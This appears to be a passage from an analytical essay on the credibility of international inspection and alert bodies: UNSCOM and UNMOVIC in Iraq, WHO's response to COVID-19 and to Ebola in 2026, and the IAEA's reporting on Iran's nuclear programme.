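The first detailed reports appeared in the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* on 6 January 1999. Confidants of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, told the *Post* he was convinced that Washington had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus. One said that the UN "cannot be party to an operation to overthrow one of its member-states". Annan's spokesman issued a denial the same day. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) stated that Annan had "only rumours" and was not pressing Butler to resign, though some of his advisers had told the *Post* that he was. According to *Time*, American officials suspected Annan's staff of leaking the story to put an end to UNSCOM.

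Butler denied ever approving help that served one state's own purposes. The White House maintained that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to overthrow the Iraqi government. Iraq announced that it would never again allow any inspections. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and with France and China it wanted the Council to lift sanctions and rely on long-term monitoring. In February Butler said he would leave when his term ended in June.

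The spying scandal did not cause the breakdown in Iraq. Iraq had stopped weapons inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the United States and Britain had bombed it in December, all before the newspaper reports. Iraq had also shut out the IAEA, which had not used the American base and was not part of the scandal. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had told Ekéus that Saddam had little interest in cooperating if the United States insisted on removing him regardless. The eavesdropping probably mattered more at the UN in New York, where it gave Iraq's defenders an argument against UNSCOM's return that even Iraq's critics found hard to answer.

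### The redesign

The Security Council asked a panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, how to restart inspections. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. In its report, which Amorim (1999) sent to the Council with his *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels established*, the panel credited the inspectors with eliminating "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes". UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and for the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. A panel made up largely of inspectors was likely to approve of their work, but later searches in Iraq supported its conclusion. Much of what UNSCOM reported was correct, even though its independence was compromised.

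In December 1999 the Council created UNMOVIC along the lines the panel had proposed. Inspectors would now be UN employees, bound by the Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments, and the UN would recruit them as widely as possible across the world. Blix, who became chairman in March 2000, promised to dismiss anyone he found also working for another agency. He moved the inspectors' transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. Iraqi oil sales funded UNMOVIC, so it did not depend on donors.

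Sixteen outside experts and diplomats, some from the five permanent members of the Security Council, formed a College of Commissioners. They met at least every three months, and Blix had to consult them on his written reports but did not need their consent. A forum report by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, criticized the new resolution for focusing more on supervising the chairman than on controlling Iraq. UNMOVIC was closer to the Council as a whole than UNSCOM had been, but that may have been a fair exchange for depending less on any one member.

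The most distinctive change was that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get none back. The inspectors still needed this intelligence because, as Blix explained in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, defectors go to governments and not to the UN. He planned to have one specialist receive all of it and judge it critically. Only that specialist and Blix would see it, and the government that supplied it would decide whether anyone else could use it.

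In practice, UNMOVIC applied the rule less strictly than its name suggests. Blix acknowledged that UNMOVIC would have to tell governments what it was interested in. He also told the Iraq Inquiry that inspectors had probably let intelligence suppliers know whether a tip had led to anything, though a rigid reading of the rule would have made the suppliers wait for his reports to the Council. Such feedback helps an intelligence service test its informants, but it is far less valuable than a recording of an army's conversations. The rule also did not protect UNMOVIC from false or selective information. Blix thought there was almost as much disinformation as valid information, and he relied on the critical specialist to deal with it.

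### Ekéus's objection

Ekéus thought the Council was wrong to dissolve UNSCOM. He told the Iraq Inquiry that it was "arguably [the] most successful inspection regime in disarmament history", according to the inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. He blamed the British government and its foreign secretary, Robin Cook, for pushing the decision through despite American doubts. In 2000 he had denied that UNMOVIC was any more of a UN body than UNSCOM. Both were funded with Iraqi money, he said, and UNSCOM's staff had signed contracts with the same obligations as other UN field staff.

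He had an obvious interest in defending his own organisation, but he was right that UNMOVIC's funding was hardly new, since UNSCOM had used oil money for its last two years. His point about contracts is weaker, because an inspector on loan from a government could sign the same promise as a UN employee and still depend on that government.

The redesign alone also failed to get inspectors back into Iraq. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years, and Blix believed it agreed to do so in September 2002 mainly because of the American military build-up. Keeping UNSCOM might not have worked better, though, since Iraq had refused to readmit it and three permanent members of the Council wanted a different approach.

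### What the inspectors reported in early 2003

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which demanded Iraq's immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had opened every site the inspectors wanted to see but had not answered the most important questions. *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance,' Blix tells Security* (UN News, 2003) quotes him as saying, "It is not enough to open doors." By 14 February his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. But missile experts he had convened concluded unanimously that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 kilometres.

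On 7 March, Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, reported that Iraq had destroyed 34 of these missiles under supervision. Inspectors had found no evidence of the mobile biological weapons laboratories or secret underground plants that intelligence agencies had described. He said that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, not weeks or years. Blix had thought that Iraq might very well have weapons, so he was not simply reporting what he expected. He acted as an impartial inspector should, reporting evidence against Iraq on the missiles and against American claims on the laboratories.

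Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, spoke at the same meeting. His report, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, covered 218 inspections at 141 sites and addressed two well-known American and British concerns.

Iraq tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. American officials believed these were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Iraq said they were for ordinary rockets 81 millimetres wide, but it was unclear why a simple rocket needed such precisely made tubes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pieced together an explanation from design documents, purchasing records and minutes of committee meetings. It found that Iraqi engineers had copied the measurements of a few imported rockets before 1987. When the copies performed badly, successive committees changed the specifications. The IAEA concluded that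 the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one.

The IAEA also examined documents from several governments that appeared to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that they were not authentic. ElBaradei said that after three months of intrusive inspections, the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme".

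### Washington's answer

The American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, replied at the same UN Security Council meeting that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from deciding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and that one had come to light soon afterwards. He also cited experts from an unnamed European country who found Iraq's specifications for the tubes at least 50% more exact than is usual for rocket casings. This accurately described what was puzzling about the specifications, but it did not address the IAEA's explanation of how they had come about.

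Russia and France accepted the inspectors' reports and argued that inspections were working. But both had wanted to end sanctions for years and were now trying to prevent a war, so their agreement with Blix and ElBaradei doesn't prove that they trusted the inspectors more than Washington did.

On 16 March, Vice-President Dick Cheney told NBC News that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong" and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing (*Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney*, 2003). The IAEA had indeed failed before 1991, but its inspectors could then visit only the sites that a government declared, whereas in 2003 they could go anywhere without notice. American officials had made the same mistake. Cheney recalled hearing before the 1991 war that Iraq was eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon, when the true figure was one or two.

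An internal CIA paper of 11 March, *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), did not dispute one IAEA finding, that the Niger documents were not authentic. It noted that the United States had expressed concern about their veracity when passing them to the inspectors. Specialists could check the documents' authenticity for themselves by comparing letterheads and signatures. Five days later, Cheney disagreed with the IAEA on the much broader question of whether Iraq had a nuclear programme, which no single document could settle.

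### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group. Its final head was Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman. The group concluded in its main report, in 2004, that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and judged that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found only some old, abandoned munitions.

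These conclusions match ElBaradei's on every main point. They also fit Blix's reports, although he was careful to say only that his inspectors had not found chemical or biological weapons, not that Iraq had none. The group's findings are persuasive because it worked for a government that had strong reasons to want weapons found. The group did support one of Cheney's suspicions, concluding that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended. But the inspectors were supposed to stay in Iraq indefinitely to watch for any attempt to do so.

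### Why being right was not enough

The inspectors had searched and found nothing, which is the opposite of an alert. How much that should reassure a government depends on how often it thinks inspectors would miss a hidden programme. Suppose a government is 90% sure a programme exists and thinks a round of inspections has an even chance of finding it. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be 82% sure. Even if it thinks they would find a real programme nine times out of ten, it should still be 47% sure. Both figures are well above the 25% threshold for action in the earlier example of a $5 billion precaution.

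More time could have changed this. If each further search had an independent 50% chance of finding any hidden weapons, the first government's belief that Iraq had them would fall below 25% after the fifth search that found nothing. Real inspections would reassure a government more slowly, because a skilled hider may defeat every search in the same way. The calculation still supports Blix's request for months instead of days.

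More time probably would not have persuaded Washington. When the interviewer asked what would happen if Saddam handed over everything, Cheney replied that Saddam would soon be "right back in business again". The only acceptable outcome Cheney could think of was for Saddam to disarm completely and leave the country. The inspectors' findings about present weapons can't settle the matter for a government that reasons this way, however much it trusts them. The war is therefore poor evidence that UNMOVIC's design failed to make it credible, but it does show that accurate findings from a well-designed body may not change a decision made on other grounds.

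There is better, though not conclusive, evidence that the redesign dealt with the charge of spying. UNMOVIC had removed the main practices behind the scandal, and Russia, which had wanted UNSCOM abolished, now called for stronger inspections. Russia also offered UNMOVIC an aircraft with night vision, and Germany offered drones, so that the inspectors would depend less on American surveillance. Both governments opposed the war and so had good reason to help inspections succeed, but they could have called for more inspections without offering equipment.

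### The attempt to remove ElBaradei

The United States later opposed giving ElBaradei a third term at the IAEA. Its stated reason was that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two terms, but it was also unhappy with his record on Iraq and his approach to Iran. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had searched intercepts of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats for material to use against him. The United States failed to find a rival candidate with enough support and dropped its objection in June 2005. The IAEA's Board of Governors then reappointed him by consensus.

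ElBaradei kept his job, and later that year he and the IAEA won the Nobel Peace Prize. But UNMOVIC's rules on contracts, funding and intelligence would not have prevented this kind of pressure, because governments still choose who leads a secretariat. If the campaign had succeeded, any state that the next Director-General accused could easily have argued that he was trying to avoid being removed like his predecessor.

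## WHO and COVID-19

WHO can't send anyone into a country without an invitation, whereas the weapons inspectors in Iraq could enter any site without notice. WHO also gets most of its information about an outbreak from the affected government. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these limits made it hard to tell whether WHO was favouring China or lacked the means to find out more. The United States decided that WHO was favouring China and left the organisation in January 2026.

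### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The affected state is supposed to notify WHO. WHO can also learn of an outbreak from news reports, doctors' mailing lists or other governments, but must then ask the affected state to verify it. The state has 24 hours to give a first answer, though WHO cannot compel it to answer. If the state turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is serious enough, WHO may tell other governments what it knows.

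The Director-General chooses the Emergency Committee from a roster of experts. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state, which may also present its case to the committee. The committee only advises, and the Director-General can overrule it. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, although nine members opposed this and six supported it.

In 2020 the regulations offered only a yes or a no, with no intermediate level of alert.

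### Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

WHO declared its first emergency under these rules in April 2009, a week after the United States reported cases of a new H1N1 swine flu. In June it announced a pandemic, and governments bought huge quantities of vaccine. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness. France used about 6 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered.

Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 flu pandemic and of being too close to the drug industry. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that experts who helped to write WHO's advice on pandemic flu had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it. WHO had not published these interests. It had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from lobbying, so nobody outside could check whether they had conflicts too. In 2011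 a review committee under the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. The alarm has looked less excessive since 2012, when Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, many times the number that laboratories had confirmed.

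Five years later, critics accused WHO of waiting too long. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it would anger the affected African governments and damage their countries' economies. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, called the delay unjustifiable. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

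### From the first reports to a "pandemic"

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, China, posted a notice on its website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO's office in China found the notice, and WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for responding, and reported 44 cases. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease.

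In its first public timeline, in April 2020, WHO stated that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cluster. Many readers took this to mean that China had notified WHO. In a fuller version in June, WHO made clear that its own staff had found the commission's notice, and critics in Washington treated the correction as an admission.

WHO's first notice, published on 5 January, relayed the Chinese investigators' view that there was no evidence of significant spread between people. Thailand found the first case outside China on 13 January. The next day WHO posted on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of spread between people. A few hours earlier, WHO specialist Maria Van Kerkhove had told reporters that limited spread, especially within families, was possible. Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese government expert, confirmed on 20 January that people were infecting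 each other.

The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare a global emergency. Opponents pointed to the small number of cases abroad and complained that the regulations left them no middle option. China locked down Wuhan on the second day of the meeting. Tedros announced that there was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. He flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January, and declared a global emergency two days later.

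In the speech announcing the declaration, Tedros insisted that it was not a vote of no confidence in China. He praised China for quickly sequencing and sharing the virus's genome, and for its "commitment to transparency". A joint team of WHO and Chinese experts that toured China in February praised the country's containment effort in similarly strong terms. On 11 March, with about 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic and complained of "alarming levels of inaction".

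WHO's staff had been much less complimentary in private. In June 2020 the Associated Press (AP) published extracts from recordings of their meetings in early January. Michael Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, feared a repeat of SARS, when China had hidden the extent of an outbreak, and said this kind of thing had not happened in Congo. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained that officials were giving him information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. The AP also found that Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the genome more than a week before China released it, and had published it only after a team in Shanghai put its own version online without permission.

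### Taiwan's email

Taiwan is not a member of WHO because China claims it as a province and blocks its admission. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO about news reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan. The agency noted that the local authorities did not think the illness was SARS and had isolated the patients, and it asked WHO to share any information.

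Taiwan later argued that its email to WHO was a warning of human-to-human spread. The email used "atypical pneumonia," a common term for SARS in the region, and Taiwan said a doctor would understand why patients were being isolated. President Donald Trump and other critics accused WHO of ignoring the warning to please China. WHO answered that the email did not mention spread between people and was a request for information.

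Taiwan published the text of its email to WHO in April 2020, and the text supports WHO's description of it. The email was based on news reports that WHO had also seen. But Taiwan drew a more cautious conclusion from those reports and began inspecting passengers arriving from Wuhan on the evening it sent the email. Because Taiwan was excluded from WHO, its doctors could not easily press that view in meetings about the outbreak. Taiwan's complaint about its exclusion is fair, but the email does not prove that WHO suppressed a warning.

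### Was WHO biased towards China?

Critics have argued that WHO delayed the declaration for China's sake. How long WHO took in other emergencies is a reasonable test of this:

| Emergency | First report or official outbreak | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 2009 | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
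| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |

In eastern Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times, including once after Ebola had crossed into Uganda. A respiratory virus spreads much faster than Ebola, so the 30-day delay over COVID-19 was more harmful than an equal delay over Ebola would have been. But WHO waited longer over Ebola in Guinea and Congo, which have far less influence than China, so pleasing China was probably not its only reason for waiting. The emails from 2014 suggest that WHO's officials are reluctant to upset accused states in general.

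In May 2020, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that, according to German intelligence, Xi had asked Tedros on 21 January to hold back information about person-to-person spread and delay a global warning. WHO denied that the two had spoken that day or ever talked by telephone. The request would also have made little sense, since China had publicly confirmed such spread the day before.

Caution after the swine flu episode could also explain the delay. Didier Houssin, who chaired the Emergency Committee in 2020, had been France's top health official when the country bought the vaccines that went unused. But nobody has shown that this influenced him, and the committee's members also knew that critics had harshly attacked WHO for waiting in 2014.

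WHO's praise of China is harder to defend. Its staff needed China's data and feared that criticism would end what access they had, which is a good explanation of why Tedros flattered the government, but the flattery was still inaccurate. The organisation best placed to know that China was not being transparent told other governments that it was, and they could not tell tactful praise from a real assessment.

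WHO's weak legal powers only partly excuse Tedros's praise of China. In 2003, before the current regulations existed, Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland publicly criticised China for concealing SARS, and WHO warned travellers to stay away from parts of the country. Tedros could therefore have criticised China without new powers, although he might have lost access. WHO does thank most affected governments, and in May 2026 it thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness". Trump himself thanked China for its "efforts and transparency" on 24 January 2020. But Ryan's private remark about Congo suggests that WHO's staff knew China was the worse partner while their Director-General was presenting it as a model.

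Critics also complain that WHO opposed travel restrictions, as China did. WHO gave much the same advice about Ebola in 2014, 2019 and 2026, when it had no Chinese interests to protect. On timing and travel, WHO seems to have treated China much as it treated others. But its public praise of China gave governments a good reason to doubt what it told them about the country.

### The Independent Panel and the "lost month"

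In May 2020 WHO's members asked for an independent review of the pandemic response. Tedros, WHO's Director-General, appointed two former heads of government to lead it, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. They chose the other members of the Independent Panel, including Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese doctor who had advised his government on the outbreak. A suspicious government could object that Tedros had chosen the Panel's leaders and that Zhong was a member, but the Panel criticised China, WHO and most other governments.

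In its January 2021 interim report, the Panel found that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, objected that China had acted decisively on incomplete information and that its early measures had reduced infections and deaths. She added that other countries should examine their own responses.

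The Panel's final report, in May 2021, called February 2020 a "lost month". Between the declaration on 30 January and Tedros's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March, cases outside China rose to more than 37,000. Most governments still had time to prepare hospitals, buy equipment and expand testing. A declaration a week earlier would probably have helped only governments willing to use the extra time, which counts against the view that WHO's slowness in January was the main cause of the disaster.

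Perceived bias also poorly explains how governments responded to the alert in February. A government that thinks WHO shields China should find a WHO warning about China unusually convincing, as it would any secretariat's alert about its own patron. Some governments may have discounted the alert because it came with a lot of praise and reassurance. The Panel's "wait and see" explanation is simpler and also applies to governments that had no particular suspicion of WHO.

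The Panel also thought the regulations limited WHO. It recommended that WHO be able to publish information about an outbreak without the affected government's approval and send experts to the country at short notice.

### Advice on travel

When Tedros declared the emergency, he recommended against restrictions on travel and trade. The next day, the United States announced a ban on foreign travellers from China. About a week after the declaration, WHO had identified 72 states that were restricting travel. Only 23 of them had officially told WHO, although the regulations require states to report such measures.

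An entry ban does little harm to a country that receives few visitors from the affected country, which suffers most of the damage. That makes bans attractive even to a government that thinks the danger is small. The prospect of a ban also gives affected countries a reason to report late. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa, and South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for good science.

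### The search for the origin

In May 2020, WHO's members also asked it to find out where the virus had come from. A team of 17 international and 17 Chinese experts worked in Wuhan in early 2021. They judged it likely or very likely that the virus had reached people through another animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had escaped from a laboratory.

Tedros did not accept the second judgement. On the day of publication, in March 2021, he said that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. The United States and 13 other governments issued a statement with similar complaints. In July he proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China's deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan as disrespectful to common sense. Washington had called Tedros China's puppet, but he was now publicly disagreeing with China on the issue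 it cared about most. Advisers are more credible when they speak against their known bias, so this should have raised his credibility in Washington, but there is little sign that it did.

WHO then set up a standing group of outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. In June 2025 the group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary information, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals in Wuhan's markets, and records of the laboratories' work and safety. One member had resigned, and three others asked the group to remove their names from the report.

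The joint team gave a firm answer without the data to support it. The later group's weaker answer, with its list of what China had withheld, is more useful to a suspicious state. Neither group could settle the matter, because a secretariat without the power to inspect cannot obtain evidence that the accused state refuses to hand over.

### The United States leaves

On 14 April 2020 Trump announced that he was stopping American payments to WHO, then its largest source of money, and accused it of mismanaging the outbreak and covering it up. In May he wrote to Tedros demanding that WHO prove its independence from China within 30 days, but before the deadline he announced that the United States was ending its relationship with WHO. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office in January 2021.

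Trump restarted the withdrawal when he returned to office on 20 January 2025, and the United States left a year later. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives three reasons: WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from the "inappropriate political influence" of its members. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also accused WHO of withholding information that could have saved American lives.

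WHO called the US reasons for withdrawing untrue and described itself as impartial towards all its members, according to Mexico Business News' *World Health Organization Responds to US Withdrawal Notification*. Nation Dates NZ's *WHO 2026* (2026) reports that WHO conceded that no organisation or government had got everything right over COVID-19 but stood by its response. Argentina had also announced that it would leave. It soon faced a growing hantavirus outbreak that needed international monitoring, according to a letter to Rubio on the website of the Office of Senator Kaine.

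### The amended regulations

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency" category for an infectious disease that is spreading widely across several states, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption.

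The amendments did not fix the main weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed letting WHO act on outside reports without first asking the affected state to verify them, giving states 48 hours to accept or refuse WHO's help on the ground, and adding a lower level of alert. The members did not adopt these proposals, which many governments thought would intrude on their sovereignty.

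Rubio and Kennedy rejected the amendments in July 2025, also on grounds of sovereignty. They argued that the text was vague and could let WHO influence American decisions on lockdowns and other emergency measures. WHO pointed out that it has no power to order lockdowns, and the amendments did not give it that power. The American position was difficult for any reformer to satisfy, because the United States blamed WHO for not getting the truth out of China but also objected to international rules that might bind its own government.

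### Ebola in 2026

The Ebola emergency of May 2026 was the first under the amended regulations and the first since the American withdrawal. Two days later, Rubio complained that WHO had been "a little late" in identifying the outbreak. According to News Central TV's *Rubio Slams WHO Over Late Ebola Response*, a senior State Department official added that WHO had taken ten days to confirm it. LBCI's *WHO says US criticism of Ebola response may be due to* (2026) reports Tedros's suggestion that the criticism might come from a "lack of understanding" of the regulations. National governments are responsible for tracking disease, and WHO gives them technical support.

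The United States may itself have contributed to the delay. Völkerrechtsblog links the late detection to the cancellation of about 80% of American global health aid awards, which had paid for thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks. In Axios' *Ebola outbreak raises alarms about Trump's global health moves* (2026), Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, calls it "simplistic" to blame the administration for the late detection, though he considers the cuts and the withdrawal very damaging.

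The American government took the danger seriously. Within a week of the declaration it had extended its entry ban to permanent residents, and in July it began to stop American citizens from flying home until they had been out of Congo for 21 days. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens* (2026) lists a further renewal of the ban on 10 November. This does not prove that Washington trusted WHO's alert, since the CDC had about 130 staff of its own in Congo and Uganda. But Washington complained that WHO had warned too late, not that it had raised a false alarm.

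*Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), by the American health policy research group KFF, found that the United States also funded the response at least as fast as in earlier Ebola outbreaks, but worked differently with international partners. KFF could not tell what the consequences of that difference would be.

Other states that were still WHO members also ignored its travel advice. By 1 June the Bahamas, Bahrain and Jordan had joined Canada in barring many travellers from the affected region, according to the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). The European Union's health committee agreed with WHO and decided that even screening arrivals was unnecessary. Rwanda closed its border with eastern Congo. Uganda, itself under other states' travel restrictions, closed its border with Congo despite WHO's objections,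 according to AJMC (2026), an American medical publisher.

Tedros asked governments to reconsider their travel bans and warned that bans could discourage countries from reporting outbreaks openly, according to The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). Few of these governments had a strong reason to listen, because the next outbreak would probably start in another country.

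The alert itself was clearly justified. In the May declaration, WHO listed eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Congo and warned that the true outbreak was probably much larger. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 12,550 confirmed cases there and 6,209 deaths by 2 December.

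## The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA sends its findings on Iran's nuclear programme to a board of governments that includes the United States, which bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran complains that some of the agency's evidence is false, that the agency is selective about whom it criticises, and that Iran's enemies use its reports to justify force. These complaints need separate answers, because an accurate report can be selective and governments can use even a fair report to justify going to war.

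### From a swab to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material through inspections and monitoring called safeguards. Inspectors count and weigh uranium, seal containers, run cameras and wipe surfaces with cotton swabs. Laboratories in several countries search the swabs for stray particles, and the agency compares all the results with what the state has declared. A particle of processed uranium in a building where the state declared no nuclear work suggests that the declaration is incomplete, though it doesn't show what the work was for.

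The Director General reports the results to the Board of Governors, usually every three months. The Board votes on whether they amount to non-compliance. If it finds non-compliance, the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, requires the Board to report this to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

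Iran's accusations concern different steps in this process, but its officials often treat them as one. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Iran's mission likewise calls the Board's resolutions flawed in Voice of Vienna's *Iran Says Nuclear Inspections Cannot Return to Normal* (2026). But even if governments voted for entirely political reasons, that would not be evidence that inspectors misread a swab sample.

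Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, has accused Director General Rafael Grossi himself of "deliberate bias against Iran", as Dawn's *Tehran accuses IAEA chief of ‘deliberate bias against Iran’* (2026) reported in June. This is the more serious charge for a body that issues alerts, because Grossi is responsible for what its reports contain.

### The first referral

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building two undeclared nuclear plants. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden its uranium enrichment work for 18 years. He added that there was so far no evidence linking this work to a weapons programme. John Bolton, a senior American official, called that finding "impossible to believe". As in Iraq, ElBaradei reported evidence against the accused state but did not adopt Washington's conclusion.

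The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 and voted on 4 February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Russia and China abstained on the finding but voted for the referral and for the Council's first sanctions in December 2006.

Iran's defenders could reasonably point to South Korea, an American ally, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. ElBaradei reported this too and called it a matter of serious concern, but the Board made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea's experiments involved tiny amounts, and its government disclosed the enrichment and cooperated with inspectors, whereas Iran had concealed whole facilities and changed its account of them several times. These differences justify a milder response to South Korea. But the Statute does not define how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance,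 so the Board can be lenient with a friendly state. The secretariat reported both cases in detail, so the limited evidence of favouritism concerns the Board.

### Evidence from Iran's enemies

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that they said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described tests of high explosives and a missile warhead that seemed designed to carry a nuclear device. Iran called them forgeries. ElBaradei complained in 2008 that he could not pass some of the documents on to Iran, because governments had shown them to the agency without handing them over. Iran therefore had to answer an accusation without seeing all the evidence.

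Inspectors still have good reasons to accept intelligence from governments. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that inspectors and intelligence agencies have complementary strengths. Governments admit international inspectors because they regard them as legitimate, but intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret site. Acton noted that intelligence sharing had become more common, particularly over Iran.

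Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that governments often want to expose a rival's violation, but that publishing the evidence could reveal a spy or an intercepted telephone line. Governments can reduce this risk by giving the evidence to an international body that can keep secrets, which can analyse it and act on it without circulating it. Carnegie and Carson tested this by gathering new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examining every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

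The result on sharing is the more convincing of the two. A fall in suspected facilities might mean that states built fewer or that they hid them better, and new legal powers that inspectors gained in the 1990s could account for some of the decline. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that secret sharing gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. Secrecy persuades the United States to share evidence with the IAEA, but it also prevents Iran from checking that evidence.

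States with large intelligence services can also choose which violations to report to the agency. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that governments that enforce the nuclear rules publicise violations selectively, because exposing too many could make other states feel threatened or conclude that cheating is common.

Russia has objected to the agency's use of such material. From about 2012 it criticised a new approach in which the IAEA uses everything it knows about a state, including what foreign governments tell it, to decide how closely to inspect that state. Russian diplomats feared that this would let Western intelligence agencies decide which states to suspect. The agency had weakened its own case. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) observed that specialists had spent a decade changing the safeguards system without explaining the changes to member states.

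The uranium traces behind the latest referral are a better test of whether evidence from a hostile source is unreliable. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly identified another warehouse, at Turquzabad, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took swabs there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. They later found more at other undeclared sites, including two that Iran had kept them out of for months.

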